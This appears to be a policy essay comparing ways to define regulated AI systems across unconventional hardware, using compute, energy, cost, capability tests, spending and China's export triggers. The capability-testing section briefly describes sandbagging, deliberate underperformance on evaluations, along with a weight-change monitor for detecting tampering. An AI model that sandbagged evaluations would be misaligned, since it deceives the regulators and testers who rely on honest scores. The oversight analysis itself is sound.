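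An independent laboratory could measure a machine's performance on a reference task if the owner cooperated. Makers might tune their machines to a published task, as they already do with other benchmarks, so the laboratory would have to keep some tasks secret. The laboratory could also overrate a fast machine that does only one harmless job, such as sorting images, if the reference task was too similar to that job.

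### Energy, cost or time

Electricity and money leave records whatever the hardware:

> This rule applies to any training run that uses more than 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, costs more than $10 million, or occupies a machine worth that much for more than 100 days.

The time limit needs a second condition because it would otherwise cover a laptop left running for a year. H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed would use about 12 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁵ operations, and the energy limit is slightly below that.

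The EU already accepts a training run's likely cost, duration and energy use as evidence of compute. Annex XIII of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, lists criteria the Commission must consider before designating an individual model. One is training compute, which the Commission can measure in operations or infer from "a combination of other variables", including these three. The word "combination" suggests that one of these figures alone may not be enough. The Commission can use this substitute only for individual designations, because the automatic presumption at 10²⁵ refers solely to floating-point operations.

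Energy use is a poor trigger for oversight of the machines that would worry a regulator most. Hardware 100 times as efficient as an H100 could do the same training with about 0.12 gigawatt-hours, far below the limit. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* points out that high consumption can contribute to a systemic-risk classification, which gives developers another reason to save energy. This is good for the climate, but an energy-based trigger gives the most efficient hardware the least scrutiny.

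Grid companies can measure a building's total electricity use, but they would need the developer's help to separate a training run from everything else. *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that developers of general-purpose models must already document energy use. The method for measuring it is still under discussion. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a European Commission study of how to measure the energy consumed in both training and use.

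Cost is even harder to determine. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million, whereas the rental price used earlier for GPT-4 implies about $50 million. The gap may arise because owning chips costs less per hour than renting them. This gap would have mattered under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. A run just above 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million by the lower estimate and $500 million by the higher one. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether to include the cost of staff and failed experiments.

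A fixed cost limit also allows more computation as prices fall. If the price of computation continues to fall by a factor of 1.35 a year, $7 million will buy about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in ten years. This is acceptable if the limit is meant to identify the richest developers, but not if it is meant to prevent a particular level of capability.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* instead proposes requiring makers of accelerators for small devices to publish the energy needed to produce one output on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs at similar accuracy. On its own, this figure shows only that a chip is efficient, not how many chips the owner has or whether those chips can do harder tasks.

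The figure becomes more useful when combined with power consumption:

outputs per second = power ÷ energy per output

With one kilowatt, Loihi 2 chips could classify up to 400 million digits per second, while GPUs could classify 33,000 to 100,000. An inspector who knew only a building's power supply could use such figures to estimate the most work that a given type of chip could do there. The estimate would be meaningful only if the benchmark resembled the work being monitored, and classifying digits is very different from writing attack software.

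### Demonstrated capability

A rule can also ignore the machine and examine what the AI can do:

> This rule applies to any system that exceeds a stated score in official tests of cyberattack, weapons design or independent operation, whatever it is made of.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act is the main existing example. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as assessed with technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Exceeding the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the capability test. A model trained on a spiking or optical machine could therefore qualify even if its operation count were zero.

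The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes individual designation as a complement to the threshold. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises compute thresholds as a shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a rule should not depend on a particular technology. Individual designation restores some of that neutrality, but it requires the Commission to examine models one by one.

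Testing a model's capabilities is less precise than counting compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's score and that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. Developers can also deliberately train a model to perform badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes statistically combining many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. This would reduce the effect of one manipulated test, although a general score could hide a dangerous specialist skill.

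The emulation shows why a single test might not be enough. If the scanned person was an accountant, the emulation might fail a cyberattack test on its first day and pass it after a year of study. Spiking chips that keep learning raise the same problem. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* suggests monitoring them with a weight-change ratio:

weight-change ratio = weights modified during a period ÷ total weights

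Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever they change a connection, so the ratio of changed connections to total connections can be calculated without revealing the weights. A chip that changes 1 million of its 100 million connections has a ratio of 1 per cent. A low, steady ratio indicates that the system is much the same as when the testers examined it. A sudden rise could indicate learning or tampering, and Kashif and colleagues suggest restricting a system if its ratio exceeds a set limit.

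However, the ratio doesn't show how much each weight changed or what effect the change had. Changing a few important connections could add a dangerous skill, while adapting to a new camera might change many connections harmlessly. A language model can also become more capable by gaining access to new tools while its ratio stays at zero. The measure depends on accurate reports from the chip, and living neurons don't report such changes. It is more useful for deciding when to retest a system than for deciding which systems to regulate.

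A capability rule would also cover some systems built for protection. A program that finds software flaws so that the software's owners can fix them might pass the same test as one built for attack. Bodies such as the UK's AISI have the skills to run these tests, but their methods are mostly designed for models that read and write text. They would need new methods to test a cell culture that receives and sends signals through electrodes.

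### The developer and its spending

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the company instead of the model. Developers now update their models almost weekly, and systems that learn continuously could make "the model" a still less useful unit. Ball adds that several thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, because much of their ability came from later training. A company remains the same legal entity through all these changes, and regulation could cover its internal systems and research practices as well as its products. Adapted to new kinds of hardware, the rule might read:

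> This rule applies to any organisation that, with its affiliates, spends more than $500 million a year developing or running AI on any kind of computer.

Tax authorities and auditors could use company accounts to apply a threshold based on a company's AI spending, without understanding the hardware. They would still have to decide which spending counts as AI, and a large company would face regulatory duties for its harmless projects too.

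The rule misses cheap projects and secret ones. Cortical Labs' plan for 1,000 CL1s in Singapore would cost about $35 million. Renting 3,400 H100s for a year, enough for the emulation, would cost about $170 million at the same price as before. The small team that Steven Byrnes imagines discovering a brain-like learning method might spend even less, and a state programme may not publish accounts. Lowering the limit to $100 million would include the emulation, but also many more ordinary businesses.

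Ball's own proposal is voluntary. Developers would get protection from some lawsuits if they accepted oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. He expects governance to provide "a modicum of order" and considers absolute control of AI development unachievable. A permanent monopoly would need something close to absolute control, and the rivals that most threatened it would have no reason to volunteer for oversight.

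### Any one of several triggers

A rule can also list alternatives so that a model has to meet only one of them. China's draft comes close to this wording:

> This rule applies to any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten leading models.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, confirms that meeting any one of the conditions is enough. The draft applies to exports of a model's weights, source code and other core technology. Akin explains that foreigners could still use a controlled model through an app or a remote connection, but installing it on computers abroad would require a licence.

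The draft was not yet law in early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported in November that the public consultation had ended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Exports of the listed technologies have had to be registered since 16 October.

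A limit on total weights can cover large models that a limit on training operations would miss. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token, so their training takes fewer operations than their size suggests. ChinaTalk considers total weights a much better measure of the leading Chinese models. However, developers choose the number of weights, so they could design a model to fall just below the limit.

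This trigger could also apply to the emulation, regardless of the amount of training or the type of computer. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. If an emulation stored a strength for each connection and officials counted these strengths as weights, it would exceed the limit about fiftyfold. The spiking rack could hold at most 128 billion weights, well below the limit. It is less clear what would count as a "weight" in a living culture.

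The ranking trigger never needs a new numerical threshold, because there is always a top ten. But according to ChinaTalk, the rankings can concern general performance, specialised ability, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name an organisation to compile them. If models are ranked by safety, one could need a licence for being among the ten safest. A secret machine would not appear in any public ranking, and a model ranked eleventh might still cause serious harm.

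*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* examines another possible trigger, a model's reach, meaning the number of people who use it. Reach matters for harms such as widespread bias. Counting users would not help a monopolist find a rival's private system, which might have only a few users.

A rule that applies when a model meets any one of several triggers misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. If each of three independent triggers missed 30 per cent of dangerous models, all three together would miss under 3 per cent. If each covered 5 per cent of harmless models, together they would cover about 14 per cent. But the three triggers in China's draft are not independent, because they all work best for conventional models that their developers have announced. Adding a capability test or a limit on equivalent operations would help more than adding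 another measure of a digital model's size.

The table shows how each definition would treat a version of each case large enough to be dangerous.

| Definition | Spiking rack | Optical hybrid | Neuron culture | Emulation | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device types | Covered | Depends on "mainly" | Covered | Missed | Customs officers and inspectors |
| Equivalent operations | Covered if it trains the model | Covered if it trains the model | No agreed conversion | Covered only if running or memory changes count | Developers, checked by auditors |
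| Reference task | Covered | Covered | Missed if it cannot take the test | Servers covered, program not assessed | Independent laboratories |
| Energy, cost or time | Missed if efficient and cheap | Missed if efficient and cheap | Uncertain; costs might reveal it | Missed if little training is needed | Grid companies and accountants |
| Capability | Covered once tested | Covered once tested | Covered if testers can communicate with it | Covered once tested, with retests | Government testing bodies |
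| Developer's spending | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Missed if run by a small organisation | Tax authorities and auditors |
| China's three triggers | Covered if the model is large or highly ranked | Covered if the model is large or highly ranked | Probably missed | Covered if connections count as weights | Developers and ranking organisations |

### Capability tests and physical evidence

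Capability tests work on any hardware, but testers need a system to test. Physical criteria such as power use, cooling equipment and purchases can help inspectors find undeclared machines, if they know what to look for. No definition in the table both works on any hardware and helps inspectors find undeclared machines.

Size is part of the difficulty with physical criteria. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The emulation's 3,400 H100s would reach about 3 per cent of that, and a neuron culture has no FLOP/s to report. A lower limit would cover more machines but produce more false alarms. If inspectors screened a million mid-sized electricity customers with a method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have 10,000 sites to visit.

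Capability tests come too late to prevent a system from being built, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes using them to examine more closely the models that a compute threshold has already flagged. The same two-step approach would suit unfamiliar hardware. Regulators could require owners of any computing installation above a modest power limit to declare what it is, and testers would then decide whether it needed restrictions. Such a broad criterion is more acceptable if a false alarm leads only to a declaration and an inspection.

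Comparing declared compute with performance could connect the two methods. Erben and colleagues suggest using scaling laws in reverse to estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores. If a developer declared 10²⁴ operations and the model performed like one trained with 10²⁶, a regulator would have reason to ask whether an analog or optical machine had done uncounted work. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, such as better training methods and data, which probably let Kimi K2.5 match Grok 4 with far less compute.

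A broadly worded capability rule could also help uncover hidden machines, because the people who work on them would know the law covered those machines. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches.

Geography limits the physical approach. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would need foreign cooperation to check most of them. The EU's rules apply to models on its own market, but the enforcer of a worldwide monopoly would care most about systems that nobody offers for sale, and would need the right to inspect sites anywhere.

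### Keeping the definition up to date

Any of these definitions will need revision as hardware changes. A law can require regular reviews, let officials amend parts of it, or assign revisions to a standing technical body. These options give the enforcer different amounts of discretion, which matters more in a permanent regime, where mistakes and abuses could last indefinitely.

Regular reviews leave the least discretion over when to reconsider the definition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which every US agency reported that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval. But an enforcer that benefits from the current wording can conclude that it needs no change. The law could make a definition expire unless it is renewed, but few governments would risk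 a gap in control of dangerous AI, so renewal might become a formality.

Delegated amendment is faster. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. *Article 52.4* (myctrl.tools) also empowers it to revise the criteria in Annex XIII. Neither provision mentions the definition of a floating-point operation. The Commission could probably add an indicator for analog machines by delegated act, but extending the operation count to computation done with currents or light might require new legislation.

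The Commission has the power to update the 10²⁵ threshold, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it had not committed to doing so, despite urging from experts and EU governments. The legal text of 27 July 2026 still has the same figure. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment to fixed intervals and would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would keep the number of regulated developers manageable but would not keep older dangerous models under control.

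American and Chinese officials have ways to act even sooner. Congress can authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. China's commerce ministry began requiring registration on the day it published its draft. In ChinaTalk's view, the data will help the ministry decide what to license. Registration could also suit a new machine whose power is uncertain, because it gives officials information before they have to settle on a definition. But the ministry also reserved the right to specify further circumstances that require registration. In a permanent regime, such a clause would let the enforcer widen the requirement at will.

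A standing technical body could respond to details that legislators would miss. It could measure a new spiking or optical machine, publish a conversion into H100-equivalents and update the figure as the hardware improved. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division with the authority to update the bill's thresholds. But a body with both technical and legal powers could declare a competitor's hardware dangerous simply because it was competitive. In MIRI's draft treaty, one check on this power is that the executive council has to approve any lasting change to the research restrictions.

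The powers could also be divided according to how severe their consequences are. A technical body could immediately require owners to register a new type of machine, while a ban or seizure would need published evidence and approval from people whom the enforcer did not appoint. Owners would need a right to have another laboratory repeat the measurements. A monopolist that also controlled the courts and the laboratories could ignore these limits, so the limits would work only if other governments kept enough power to insist on them.
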